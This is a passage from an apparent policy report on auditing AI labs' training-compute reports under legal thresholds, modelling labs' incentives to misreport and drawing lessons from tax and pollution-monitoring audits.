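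Under a relative threshold, auditors have a reason to check the highest figures, because every other lab's duties depend on them. Estornell and colleagues also find that audits are harder to design when a fixed number of places go to the top scorers. In that case, equal odds of being audited are only approximately the best policy. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, even if it goes out of date sooner.

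A lab can't avoid a trigger based on cluster size by changing its compute figure, but cluster size is a poor guide to what a large company has trained. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, that many chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. Any company of that size would trigger an audit every year, whatever it had trained. Cluster size is more useful for ruling out labs that lacked the chips to cross the threshold and for finding companies that could have crossed it but declared nothing.

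Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They suggest using this method for spot checks on models that labs say are clearly below the threshold. The method works back from a model's test results to the compute that would normally produce them, and it needs no confidential data. It works better with an average over many tests than with a single test, because compute is a poor guide to performance on any particular task.

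A trigger based on test results cannot easily distinguish an honest lab with better methods from a lab that understates its compute. Erben and colleagues themselves cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of models that needed less compute for their level of ability. This is acceptable if the trigger leads only to an audit, since an efficient lab can clear itself by showing its records, but it would be unfair to treat the test results as proof. The trigger also comes late, because there has to be a model to test.

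A mismatch between two reports can be a strong audit trigger, as the 1986 article shows. The US tax authority used computers to check each return against the wages employers had reported. Everyone knew that reporting a lower figure would lead to an audit, so they had little reason to understate their wages. The researchers concluded that the government would do better to require more reports from third parties than to refine its audit strategy. For compute, the equivalent would be a report from the cloud provider.

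Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate based on the energy used in training. They treat a difference of more than tenfold between the hardware and parameter estimates as evidence of a violation, which is reasonable for an accusation but too lax for an audit trigger. A lab whose hardware estimate was 5 × 10^25 FLOP and whose parameter estimate was 9 × 10^24 would pass, though the two differ by a factor of more than five and fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. Estimates made honestly rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a regulator could start asking questions when the difference exceeds that.

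### Is compute worth auditing?

An accurate compute figure is useful only if compute indicates risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it does so poorly. As Erben and colleagues summarise her critique, smaller models often outperform larger ones, and the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable. She also objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis, that the rules don't specify how to measure newer kinds of model, and that training compute leaves out data quality and better optimisation. A fixed threshold may also soon be out of date.

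Erben and colleagues accept several of these points. Their main reply is that the threshold needn't catch everything, because the Commission can also classify smaller models as systemic risks. They would answer the charge that the threshold is arbitrary by aiming it at the top models. To address the measurement problem, they would rely mainly on hardware estimates, which work the same way for any design. They would adjust the threshold as the data improve and the field changes.

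The reply about arbitrariness is only partly convincing. Choosing the top 10 or 20 models gives the threshold a clear purpose, but someone still has to pick the number. That choice would probably depend on how many models the regulator has the resources to assess, a reason that is more practical than scientific.

Pistillo and colleagues similarly defend the threshold as a filter. This works well for harmless models that cross the threshold, because later tests can clear them. But the filter gives nobody a reason to test a dangerous model that stays below it. The Commission has the power to classify smaller models, but this helps only if officials look at some of them. Officials would also need to check some low reports to find false ones. Random audits below the threshold could find both dangerous models and false reports, if the auditor tested the model's abilities as well as checking the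 report.

Changes in how labs build models make this more important. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the link between compute and ability had already weakened, partly because of inference compute. They described two ways the threshold could fail altogether. Labs might keep the same base models and improve them with later training that used little compute, so that abilities rose while total compute hardly changed. Or better algorithms might reduce the compute needed for a given ability faster than labs increased their spending. They saw no sign of the first and took the second more seriously, but said that measuring algorithmic progress at the frontier was too expensive for anyone to be sure.

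A partial remedy is to use different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. Pistillo and colleagues also see a case for applying some duties to open models at a lower threshold, because other people can train them further and the lab can't recall them. But each exception gives auditors something else to verify. For the biological threshold, they would have to find out how much of the training data was biological, which can be harder than counting operations.

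Hooker's critique is therefore a good reason not to spend a whole safety budget on counting FLOP, but a weaker reason to leave the count unaudited while the law relies on it. If a lab used clever methods to stay below the threshold, it has obeyed the law, and a regulator that wants to cover its model should look at what the model can do. But a lab that crossed the threshold and denied it has avoided duties that its competitors have to meet.

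### Keeping the trigger up to date

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time. Reasons to raise it are that society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous, and that regulators can assess only a limited number of models. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Europe should raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Europe has kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

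Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 and rose at that rate would have reached 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 by mid-2026. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, each allowing for about a doubling before the next. They lean towards a permanent expert body that watches the field continuously, though this would leave labs less certain about future rules. To help labs plan, the regulator could publish the range in which it expects the threshold to move. A training run typically takes two to six months, and a lab shouldn't find out halfway through that new duties apply.

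Lowering a threshold is awkward because it brings in old models as well as new ones. Erben and colleagues would do this only as a last resort and rely on other powers for dangerous smaller models. Another option is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms had become twice as efficient since the base year, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment. Using effective compute would also make audits harder, since a lab could report every operation correctly and still dispute the total.

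How quickly a threshold can change depends on the law. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, while California would need a new statute. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so. They also suggest that Congress could let an agency change a threshold immediately and take public comments afterwards.

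An audit trigger can change more easily than a legal threshold because it imposes no new safety duties. A regulator could widen its margin or adjust its test for mismatches every year as it learned from audits. The regulator should be much slower to reduce the floor, because labs may stop believing in a minimum that officials can cut whenever money is short.

### The cost of setting it too low or too high

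A legal threshold that is too low makes researchers and small companies meet duties designed for frontier labs, which may keep some out of the market, while one that is too high may let a dangerous model go unexamined. Moving the threshold also changes who has a reason to misreport. If Europe adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a lab with a run of 3 × 10^25 would no longer gain anything by understating it. Labs with runs slightly above 10^26 would have a reason to understate theirs, and these are mostly richer labs that may have more to gain from an early release.

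The lower end of the audit pool involves a similar choice between cost and deterrence. At $2 million per audit, giving each of 15 low reports a 17 per cent chance of an audit costs about $5 million a year. If the pool went down to 10^23 FLOP and contained 200 low reports, keeping the same chance would require 33 audits and cost $67 million. With only four audits, each of the 200 reports would face a 2 per cent chance, which is enough to deter a gain of $6 million but not one of $50 million.

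A pool can also be too narrow. If the auditor looked only at reports above 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a lab that had used 1.2 × 10^25 could avoid an audit by reporting 7 × 10^24, an understatement small enough to pass for an honest difference between estimates. So the pool should include reports down to at least half the threshold, and lower if the regulator can't get independent records.

When the right trigger is unclear, it makes sense to start with an audit pool that is a little too wide and narrow it later. Officials will notice if the pool is too wide, because the audits will cost too much or the odds of being audited will be too small to deter anyone. They may never notice that it is too narrow, because nobody checks for false reports outside the pool.

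## How would a lab choose its reporting strategy?

Random audits of low reports can make lying about compute not worth the risk. But a lab can also pick a favourable reading of the counting rules, train a smaller model, or invite an auditor in before anyone asks. If audits deter lying, labs may switch to one of these options instead of reporting in full.

### Five options and their costs

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a lab plans a run that comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts everything, or 0.8 × 10^25 if it leaves out disputed items such as synthetic data. The auditor checks 20 per cent of reports, an audit finds a violation half the time, and the fine is $600 million. These numbers are invented, as in the earlier examples.

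If the lab reports in full, it takes on duties that cost $50 million. A false report, meaning a figure that no reading of the rules supports, avoids the duties but brings an expected fine of

0.2 × 0.5 × $600 million = $60 million

so lying doesn't pay. If the lab counts narrowly, it also avoids the duties, and it has a defence when the auditor objects. Suppose sanctions stick in only a quarter of such cases. The expected fine is then $15 million. The lab could also train a model small enough to stay under the threshold on any count, at an assumed cost of $30 million in lost performance.

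Volunteering for an audit costs slightly more than reporting in full. If an audit takes up $5 million of staff time, volunteering adds $4 million on average for a lab that already had a one-in-five chance of being audited. That brings the total to $54 million, minus whatever the lab gains from having a verified figure.

With these numbers, the lab would count its training compute narrowly. If it couldn't, it would train the smaller model. As the deterrence formula predicts, the audits deter false reporting by making it the most expensive choice, but the regulator doesn't get a full report.

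A lab with a much larger run has fewer ways to avoid the threshold, so avoidance is mostly a problem among labs near it. No plausible reading of the rules would bring a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, under the European threshold. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An audit would also be more likely to expose such a large understatement. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, a false report would cost $108 million on average, and the lab would do best to report in full.

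### What would change the lab's mind?

The table shows how the lab's choice changes with the rules and the market. Costs are in millions of dollars. Where the regulator has settled the counting rule, narrow counting is a form of false reporting, so it no longer appears as an option.

| Situation | Full report | Narrow count | Smaller model | False report | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 15 | 30 | 60 | Narrow count |
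| Auditor checks half of all reports | 50 | 37.5 | 30 | 150 | Smaller model |
| Counting rule settled | 50 | – | 30 | 60 | Smaller model |
| Rule settled, duties cost half as much | 25 | – | 30 | 60 | Full report |
| Rule settled, smaller model loses $70 million | 50 | – | 70 | 60 | Full report |
| Rule settled, only 5 per cent of reports audited | 50 | – | 30 | 15 | False report |

More audits alone can't get this lab to report in full. Once the auditor checks more than 40 per cent of reports, narrow counting costs the lab more than $30 million, so it switches to the smaller model. Auditing more reports then makes no difference, because a lab that is truly under the threshold faces no fine.

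Clearer rules have much the same effect. If sanctions were upheld in more than half of the disputed cases, the lab would prefer training the smaller model to counting narrowly. The share would have to reach 83 per cent before even full reporting cost less than narrow counting. It is probably well below that today, because the published counting rules disagree and a lab accused of undercounting could easily cite a respectable source for its method. A regulator could leave less to dispute by ruling on a lab's method before the run starts. It would also need to keep auditing, because if nobody enforces a clear rule, the lab can profit from reporting a false figure instead of an arguable one, as the last row shows.

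To get full reports from labs near the threshold, the regulator has to reduce what they save by ending up below it. It could make the duties cheaper, for instance by reviewing evaluations quickly so that they don't delay a release, or phase them in as compute increases. Suppose half the duties, costing $25 million, applied from 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the rest from 10^25. The lab would still pay $50 million to report in full, but the smaller model would now carry half of them and cost it $55 million. With the counting rule settled, the lab would train the model it wanted and report it. The drawback is that smaller labs could save $25 million by staying below 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

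The regulator may have no reason to object to the smaller model. If compute tracks risk at all, a smaller run is a bit safer, unless the lab makes up for the lost training with methods that the count ignores. Narrow counting is harder to excuse, because the lab still trains the larger model, and a competitor that reads the rules fairly pays $35 million more.

### When rivals may be cheating

So far the cost of honesty has been fixed at $50 million, whatever other labs do. In a race it probably isn't fixed. A lab that carries out its evaluations while a rival skips them may release later and lose customers. Suppose this costs the honest lab another $30 million. Reporting in full then costs $50 million if the rival is honest and $80 million if it isn't, while a false report costs $60 million either way. (Leave narrow counting and smaller models aside for the moment.)

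The lab's choice now depends on what it believes about the rival. If x is the chance that the rival cheats, honesty is the better choice only when

50 + 30x ≤ 60

so the lab stays honest as long as it puts that chance at one in three or less. Two labs that trust each other both report honestly and pay $50 million each. If they suspect each other, they both lie and pay $60 million each on average, so mutual suspicion leaves both of them worse off.

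The more rivals a lab has, the less it needs to suspect each one before it misreports. If a lab has eleven competitors and gives each a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 43 per cent. If one early release by any of them is enough to cost the lab its $30 million, it would misreport, even though it thinks each competitor is probably honest.

The regulator could deter misreporting even by labs that suspect their rivals of it if it raised the expected fine above $80 million, which takes an audit probability of 27 per cent instead of 20. It could also try to remove the suspicion by publishing how many reports it checked and what it found. Such reassurance works only if falling behind hurts a lab more than getting ahead helps it. If a lead over an honest rival were also worth an extra $30 million, a lab would gain from misreporting even if it trusted its rival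 completely, and only the higher audit probability would help.

Labs say that their conduct depends on their rivals', at least when it comes to pausing. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Some of them cited conditions that depended on what competitors did. This suggests that regulators shouldn't treat what a lab loses by reporting honestly as a fixed number. It doesn't show that a lab would falsify a figure because it suspected a rival of doing so, since pausing is a much bigger sacrifice than reporting compute accurately.

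### Paying to prove honesty

A voluntary audit can benefit a lab even though it costs $4 million more than reporting in full. Suppose a rival is about to misreport because it suspects the lab of doing the same. If the audit convinces the rival that the lab is honest, the rival's best choice is to be honest too, and the lab avoids losing $30 million in customers. For this to work, the audit has to come before the rival decides what to report, and the rival has to trust the auditor.

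A voluntary audit is much less attractive to a lab that could count narrowly. To prefer the audit to the $15 million narrow count, the lab would need benefits worth at least $39 million, so calmer rivals wouldn't be enough. The rest would have to come from customers or insurers who ask for verified figures, or from a government that makes them a condition of its contracts. Labs may also value being seen to go first. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to host outside evaluators fits the idea that one lab's openness makes it easier for the next to be open, although both companies may have had other reasons.

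Volunteers also raise the risk of an audit for the labs that don't volunteer. If five of the 15 labs with low reports in the earlier example pay for their own audits and leave the draw, the chance of an audit for each of the other ten rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The expected cost of a false report rises from $60 million to $90 million, and that of a narrow count from $15 million to $22.5 million. The auditor has to examine volunteers just as strictly, or a dishonest lab could volunteer to avoid a stricter audit.

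### A smaller penalty for owning up

A lab may also regret a false report, or discover a mistake in one after filing it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, conclude that the penalty for coming forward should equal the expected penalty for staying silent, or fall just short of it. In their notation, the penalty for coming forward is r = ps, where p is the chance of an examination that always finds the truth and s is the full sanction. When examinations sometimes miss a violation, r falls in proportion, so in this example it would be p × d × F, or $60 million.

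With the discount, a lab that cheats and then confesses pays $60 million, the same amount it would expect to pay if it cheated and kept quiet, so labs that were deterred before are still deterred. Those that cheat anyway now come forward, and the auditor can spend its time on the other labs. A lab that dislikes risk also gains, because it pays $60 million for certain instead of facing a 10 per cent chance of losing $600 million.

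At $2 million per audit and a 20 per cent chance of one, each confession saves the auditor an average of $400,000. With a dozen or so labs, the total saving is small, and the information from the confessions is worth more. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and early news of an undeclared frontier model might also help limit any harm it causes.

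For compute, however, the penalty has to be lower than their formula suggests, because a lab that owns up also has to take on the $50 million of duties it was avoiding. If a lab that gets caught has to take them on as well, silence costs it

0.1 × ($600 million + $50 million) = $65 million

on average. It will confess only if the penalty is $15 million or less, a discount of 97.5 per cent. A regulator that offered half off for honesty would hear from nobody. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small in just this way, with modest reductions even where the chance of punishment was far below certainty.

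The discount should also shrink as the evidence grows. Once the auditor has picked the lab's report, the chance of getting caught rises from 10 to 50 per cent. By the same calculation, the lab would then confess for a penalty of up to $275 million, so there is no reason to offer it the $15 million rate. The lowest rate should also end before the model is released, because otherwise a lab could release it, win customers, confess for a small penalty and keep most of what it gained by cheating.

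Errors in audits strengthen the case for such a scheme, a result Kaplow and Shavell call perhaps surprising. If auditors sometimes miss violations or accuse the innocent, the regulator has to audit more often to deter anyone, so each confession saves more auditing. In their model every guilty party confesses, so everyone the auditor later punishes for a false report is innocent. In practice, some guilty labs would stay silent. They might know that their own chance of detection was unusually low, or not realise they had broken a rule, which is easy to imagine when the rule concerns synthetic data. Still, the better a confession scheme works, the more carefully a regulator should treat an apparent violation by a lab that didn't use it.

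A discount for coming forward would not persuade a lab that counts its compute narrowly. Staying silent has an expected cost of about $16 million, including the chance that the lab has to take on the duties, while coming forward would cost it $50 million even with a full pardon. A discount can bring in labs that know they have lied, but dealing with ambiguity requires clearer rules.

### How labs have treated other disclosure duties

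No lab is publicly known to have given a regulator a false compute figure, but there are so few checks that a false figure might have gone undetected. The closest evidence comes from a different disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required the maker of a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's six-page template. Makers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

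*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, xAI and other leading developers had not published a summary of their training content. The study behind the article, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), had found five summaries by 12 January and scored them against 242 questions on criteria such as completeness and accessibility. Four passed, including those for SmolLM, from the open-source company Hugging Face, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI project, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

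A small team could therefore meet the duty. Some of the companies without a summary had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the template requires. The French technology site Génération-NT, in *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* (2026), also named Mistral and noted that Mistral, OpenAI and Google had all released models after the duty began. More than 30 companies still had no summary when the AI Office sent its requests in late August.

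The labs' reasons for holding back are less certain. Blankvoort and colleagues write that the labs were "presumably" exploiting a grey area, because the duty applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone. According to Génération-NT, the companies cited technical complexity and said they couldn't trace every source precisely. The site suggests they feared lawsuits from copyright holders. Lawyers make a related point about a similar Californian law, AB 2013. Mondaq's *AI Legal Updates* predicts that the law's required disclosures will affect many pending cases, and Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports industry concerns that detailed disclosures would help competitors copy a lab's methods.

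All of these motives could be real, and they may differ between labs, but the deterrence formula explains the timing without them. Anyone could see that a summary was missing, so detection was certain, but the fine was zero. Misreporting compute now carries a fine but is harder to detect. Leaving a public document unpublished is also much milder than inventing a figure, so it would be a stretch to conclude that a lab that held back a summary would falsify its compute.

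A lab that faces a new reporting rule can also challenge it openly in court. xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a disclosure law, against it. In November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block the law temporarily, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A lawsuit is costly and public, but if it succeeds, the lab no longer has to comply and doesn't have to hide anything.

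Other labs might comply but disclose little. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" without defining how much detail that means, so a lab could submit a thin summary, much as it could count its compute narrowly. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws won't build accountability while the practices and standards behind a dataset stay hidden. Regulators could have the same problem with compute if they asked for a total without an itemised list.

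Labs' public disclosures about their compute are patchy. Meta published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but since then labs have mostly disclosed their compute indirectly. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for its "frontier models" under California's SB 53, so it appears to accept that it has crossed that law's threshold of 10^26 operations or is about to. It hasn't had to say by how much or with which model, so its silence on those details isn't evidence of a motive.

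Labs differ a great deal in how much they disclose when disclosure is largely voluntary. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on information sharing, and the grades ranged from B+ to D-. That spread is a reason not to plan audits around a typical lab.

### A simulated contest between firms and auditors

Real cases are scarce, so researchers have built artificial ones. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a firm that has to report on its AI system repeatedly. They study fairness in content moderation on large online platforms, and they chose their settings to resemble published audits of a European database of moderation decisions.

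The simulation runs for 12 rounds, standing for six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, the system has a true fairness score between 0 and 1, which wanders a little over time. The firm reports a score and says how large a sample it rests on, either 1,000 cases or 100. The auditor announces its schedule at the start. When it audits a round, it learns the true score and objects if the reported score m, based on n cases, is off by more than

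1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

This is the usual margin for sampling error. For a score of 0.5, it is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and 0.10 with 100, so a firm that reports on a smaller sample gets more leeway.

Burnat and Davidson test five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies. The auditor can audit once, every third round, or in four randomly chosen rounds that the firm knows in advance. It can also audit every third round and reject any sample below 500, or audit every fourth round until it finds a suspicious gap and every round after that. The compute equivalents in the table are loose analogies and don't come from the benchmark.

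| What the firm does | Loose equivalent for compute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the score from two rounds earlier | Filing an old estimate for a run that has since grown | Audits every third round caught it after about six rounds on average |
| Adds 0.05 every time | Always using the same favourable counting rule | Every policy caught it at the first audit |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Choosing whichever estimate is lowest | Caught within two or three rounds under the three policies with published results |
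| Cuts the sample to 100 and adds 0.05 | Keeping poorer records, so that the estimate is vaguer | Only the minimum sample size caught it |
| Reports honestly when an audit is due and adds 0.05 otherwise | Counting carefully only in audit years | No policy caught it |

Cutting the sample worked even if the auditor checked every round, because the false score always fell within the wider allowance for a smaller sample. It also made the firm's record look better, since the harm that the benchmark counts, among people covered by the reports but missed by the audits, was about 90 per cent lower than for a firm that added 0.05 to the score from a full sample. But a larger harm appeared among people whom the smaller sample left out. A lab that moves work outside the definition of training compute would improve its reported figure in much the same way.

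A minimum sample size stopped this, but it would also penalise a firm that really was small. For compute, the closest equivalent is a minimum standard for records, under which a lab that can't support its estimate fails the audit for that reason alone. Without one, a lab near the threshold gains from keeping bad logs, because they widen the auditor's range.

The firm that behaved only when an audit was due had to know the schedule. Burnat and Davidson call this a worst case and expect that the tactic would no longer be guaranteed to work if the auditor drew the rounds in private, though they didn't test this. The 20 per cent chance of an audit in the lab's calculation also depends on what the lab knows in advance. If the regulator draws the reports it will audit after the labs have filed them, every false report carries an expected fine of $60 million. If it announces in January which fifth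 of the labs it will audit, the other four-fifths can misreport that year without risking a fine.

The benchmark results show which kinds of audit a given tactic would defeat, but they don't predict what labs will do. Burnat and Davidson wrote the five tactics themselves, and the simulated firm follows its assigned tactic to the end without weighing fines or learning from getting caught. Evidence of how often real companies try such tactics would have to come from the records of regulators who have audited companies for decades.

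## What do audits in tax, pollution control and nuclear safeguards show?

### Spanish firms just below €6 million

Since 1995, a special unit of Spain's tax authority has monitored firms that report more than about €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below this threshold face the same taxes and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average. The main benefit of staying below the threshold is therefore a lower chance of having accounts examined closely. This makes the Spanish threshold a good test of how companies react to an audit trigger without the safety duties that come with a compute threshold.

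Many firms reported revenue just below the line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied company accounts from 1995 to 2007, using 285,570 yearly observations of firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They counted the firms in bands about €60,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the line. The curve estimates how many firms would have reported each level of revenue if the unit hadn't existed. The surplus of firms just below the line, relative to the curve, is called bunching, and it should match a shortage just above.

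On average, firms in the affected range reported €121,000 less than they otherwise would have, or about 2 per cent of their revenue. That average includes firms that didn't react, and those that did cut their reported revenue by an estimated €382,000 or more. The bunching is well established, but estimates of its size vary. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve put the overall average between €106,000 and €151,000, and a 2015 working paper by the same economists put it at €94,000.

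The number of firms reporting revenue just above the line was still about two-thirds of what the curve predicted, though these firms could have escaped the unit by reporting slightly less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez think concealment was too expensive for them, because a firm that hides sales may need a second set of books and may have to turn away customers who pay by card. Some managers may also have been honest. A model in which every lab cheats as soon as it would gain from cheating would therefore probably overestimate how many labs would cheat.

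A firm can report revenue below €6 million by selling less or by hiding some of its sales, and its spending on materials helps distinguish the two. Suppose a firm sells €6.3 million of goods and spends €4.8 million, or 76 per cent of its revenue, on materials. If it cuts production to €5.95 million, its spending on materials also falls and stays at roughly 76 per cent of revenue. If it sells as much as before but reports only €5.95 million, its materials appear to cost 81 per cent of revenue.

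Firms can also lie about their costs. Overstating materials reduces both value-added tax and corporation tax, and understating wages reduces payroll tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez worked out what each kind of behaviour would do to the average cost shares as reported revenue passes the line:

| What the firms below the line did | Materials as a share of revenue, above the line | Wages as a share of revenue, above the line |
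|---|---|---|
| Produced less | Jump up | Jump up |
| Hid revenue | Drop | Drop |
| Hid revenue and misreported costs | Drop | Jump up |
| **Actual pattern** | **Drop, from almost 80% to 78%** | **Jump up, from 10% to 11%** |

The top row predicts a jump because a firm that cuts production to get under the line is more productive than the other firms just below it, and so spends less per euro of sales. The data fit the row in which firms hide revenue and misreport costs. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that firms can't all have been cutting production, but don't claim to have proved what caused the pattern. They also considered whether firms with many workers found it harder to hide revenue, which could produce the same pattern, but found almost no link between staff numbers and bunching across 16 sectors.

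A similar test could work for compute. Suppose a lab used 9 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but reported 0.95 × 10^25. If the cloud bill shows the true hours, the reported figure implies only 29 per cent utilisation. That is within the normal range, so it would not prove that the lab under-reported this run. But if runs reported just below the threshold consistently showed lower utilisation than runs above it, the regulator would have good reason to look for hidden compute.

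The histogram itself works poorly for AI training runs. With perhaps 20 declared runs a year, three reports just below 10^25 FLOP could easily be a coincidence, and nobody knows what smooth curve to compare them with.

Firms also reacted more strongly when their sales were better documented. The average reduction was €138,000 among wholesalers, who sell mostly to other businesses, and €81,000 among retailers. Business customers record their purchases, so an auditor can check those records against the seller's, but shoppers rarely keep receipts. Extra auditors are therefore a greater threat to firms whose transactions they can trace. For labs, this suggests that giving auditors access to cloud providers' bills would make audits more effective, but would also give labs more reason to stay below the threshold if crossing it were the only way to be audited.

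Firms didn't also bunch below the revenue limit for a lower corporation tax rate (30 per cent instead of 35), which Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found remarkable. But for most of the period the lower rate covered only about the first €90,000 of profit, so it saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year. The lack of bunching there is therefore weak evidence that firms fear auditors more than they fear taxes.

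Spain's revenue threshold applies to individual legal entities, or to groups that file their taxes together, so an ordinary subsidiary counts separately from its parent. Anecdotal evidence suggests that firms moved part of their business into new entities to stay below the threshold, which resembles compute structuring. The threshold also stayed fixed while the economy grew. The number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, but its staff hardly grew. If the number of training runs above a fixed compute threshold grows in the same way, each run will be less likely to be audited unless the regulator hires more people.

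### Danish taxpayers and other people's records

The Spanish study shows that firms avoid auditors, but it can't show how much cheating takes place without them. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority to measure that, using a representative sample of 42,784 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

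Evasion depended almost entirely on who had reported the income. According to the 2010 working paper, people evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had reported to the tax authority, and on 37 per cent of the income that only they had reported. DiGregorio and Paradisi, citing the published version, say the second figure may well exceed 40 per cent. These rates include only the evasion that auditors detected.

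Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so evasion was only about 2 per cent overall. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the American research organisation that published the working paper, attributes the low rate mainly to the difficulty of cheating when someone else has already reported the income.

The threat letters also worked. Taxpayers who expected a high chance of an audit reported more of their income before any auditor visited them. The authority chose the recipients at random, so the difference must have come from the letters. This supports the idea that a regulator should announce its audit probability in advance.

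A letter would probably affect a lab less than it affected Danish taxpayers, many of whom probably had only a vague idea of their chance of an audit before the letter corrected it. A lab with a legal department already knows roughly how many audits the regulator can afford. It is less likely to know whether the regulator will carry them out, and it would learn more about that from a record of completed audits than from an announcement.

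The stronger lesson is that it matters who reports a figure. A training compute figure that only the lab reports resembles the Danes' self-reported income, and one that a cloud provider also reports resembles a salary. But the Danish evasion rates, near 37 per cent for self-reported income and near zero for salaries, are a poor guide to what labs would do, because companies are more complicated than employees. Spanish firms must report their transactions with suppliers and customers to the tax authority, and they still seem to evade a good deal of tax.

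Companies can also move their cheating to items that no third party reports. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe a study in Ecuador in which firms that faced better checks on their revenue misreported their costs instead. In the United States, after card companies began reporting small businesses' card sales to the tax authority, the businesses reported higher revenue but also higher expenses, so their taxable income barely changed.

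For a lab, the equivalent would be to report its chip-hours accurately, because the cloud provider also reports them, but describe some of them as work that doesn't count towards the threshold. A regulator that collected only total chip-hours might therefore have accurate figures for hardware use but not for training runs, so it would also need records of what each job did.

### Pollution on the days nobody measures

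Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a fixed schedule, so anyone who wants to look clean knows which days are measured. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air in monitored areas on days when the monitors ran and days when they didn't.

The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Monitoring every sixth day covers each day of the week equally over time, so weekday traffic can't explain the gap. Zou attributes it to polluters cutting back briefly on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

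The gap varied widely from place to place. The tenth of counties with the largest gaps were closely associated with wood products and mining, according to an article by the American Economic Association. The largest gaps appeared in parts of California and Montana, southern Texas and several Midwestern states. But the satellites measured the air over a whole area, so researchers can't tell from the data which factory cut its emissions.

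Local governments may also have switched monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with the pollution alerts that counties issue from their own forecasts. They found clusters of monitors with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City, which people already suspected had been switched off deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam, took a third fewer samples on alert days.

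A factory can make the air cleaner on the day of an inspection by putting off burning waste until tomorrow. A lab can't do the same with training compute, because compute is a total that builds up over months and a one-day pause barely changes it. But a lab can adjust its paperwork and its timing. If auditors always come in March and look at the previous quarter, a lab could schedule its most questionable run for the summer. Auditors could prevent this by choosing the period at random after it has ended.

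Gaps in the logs need similar treatment. If a chip's activity log stops for a week, the regulator shouldn't assume that week was typical. It could assume the chip ran at full speed unless the lab can show what happened. This would remove the advantage of switching a log off, but it would be hard on a lab with faulty equipment, so small gaps might need an allowance.

Zou could find the pattern only because satellites measured the air even when the monitors were off. Regulators have no equivalent measure of training compute, since electricity data can't separate training from running models for customers. A similar scheme by labs could therefore go unnoticed for much longer.

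### Who pays the auditor?

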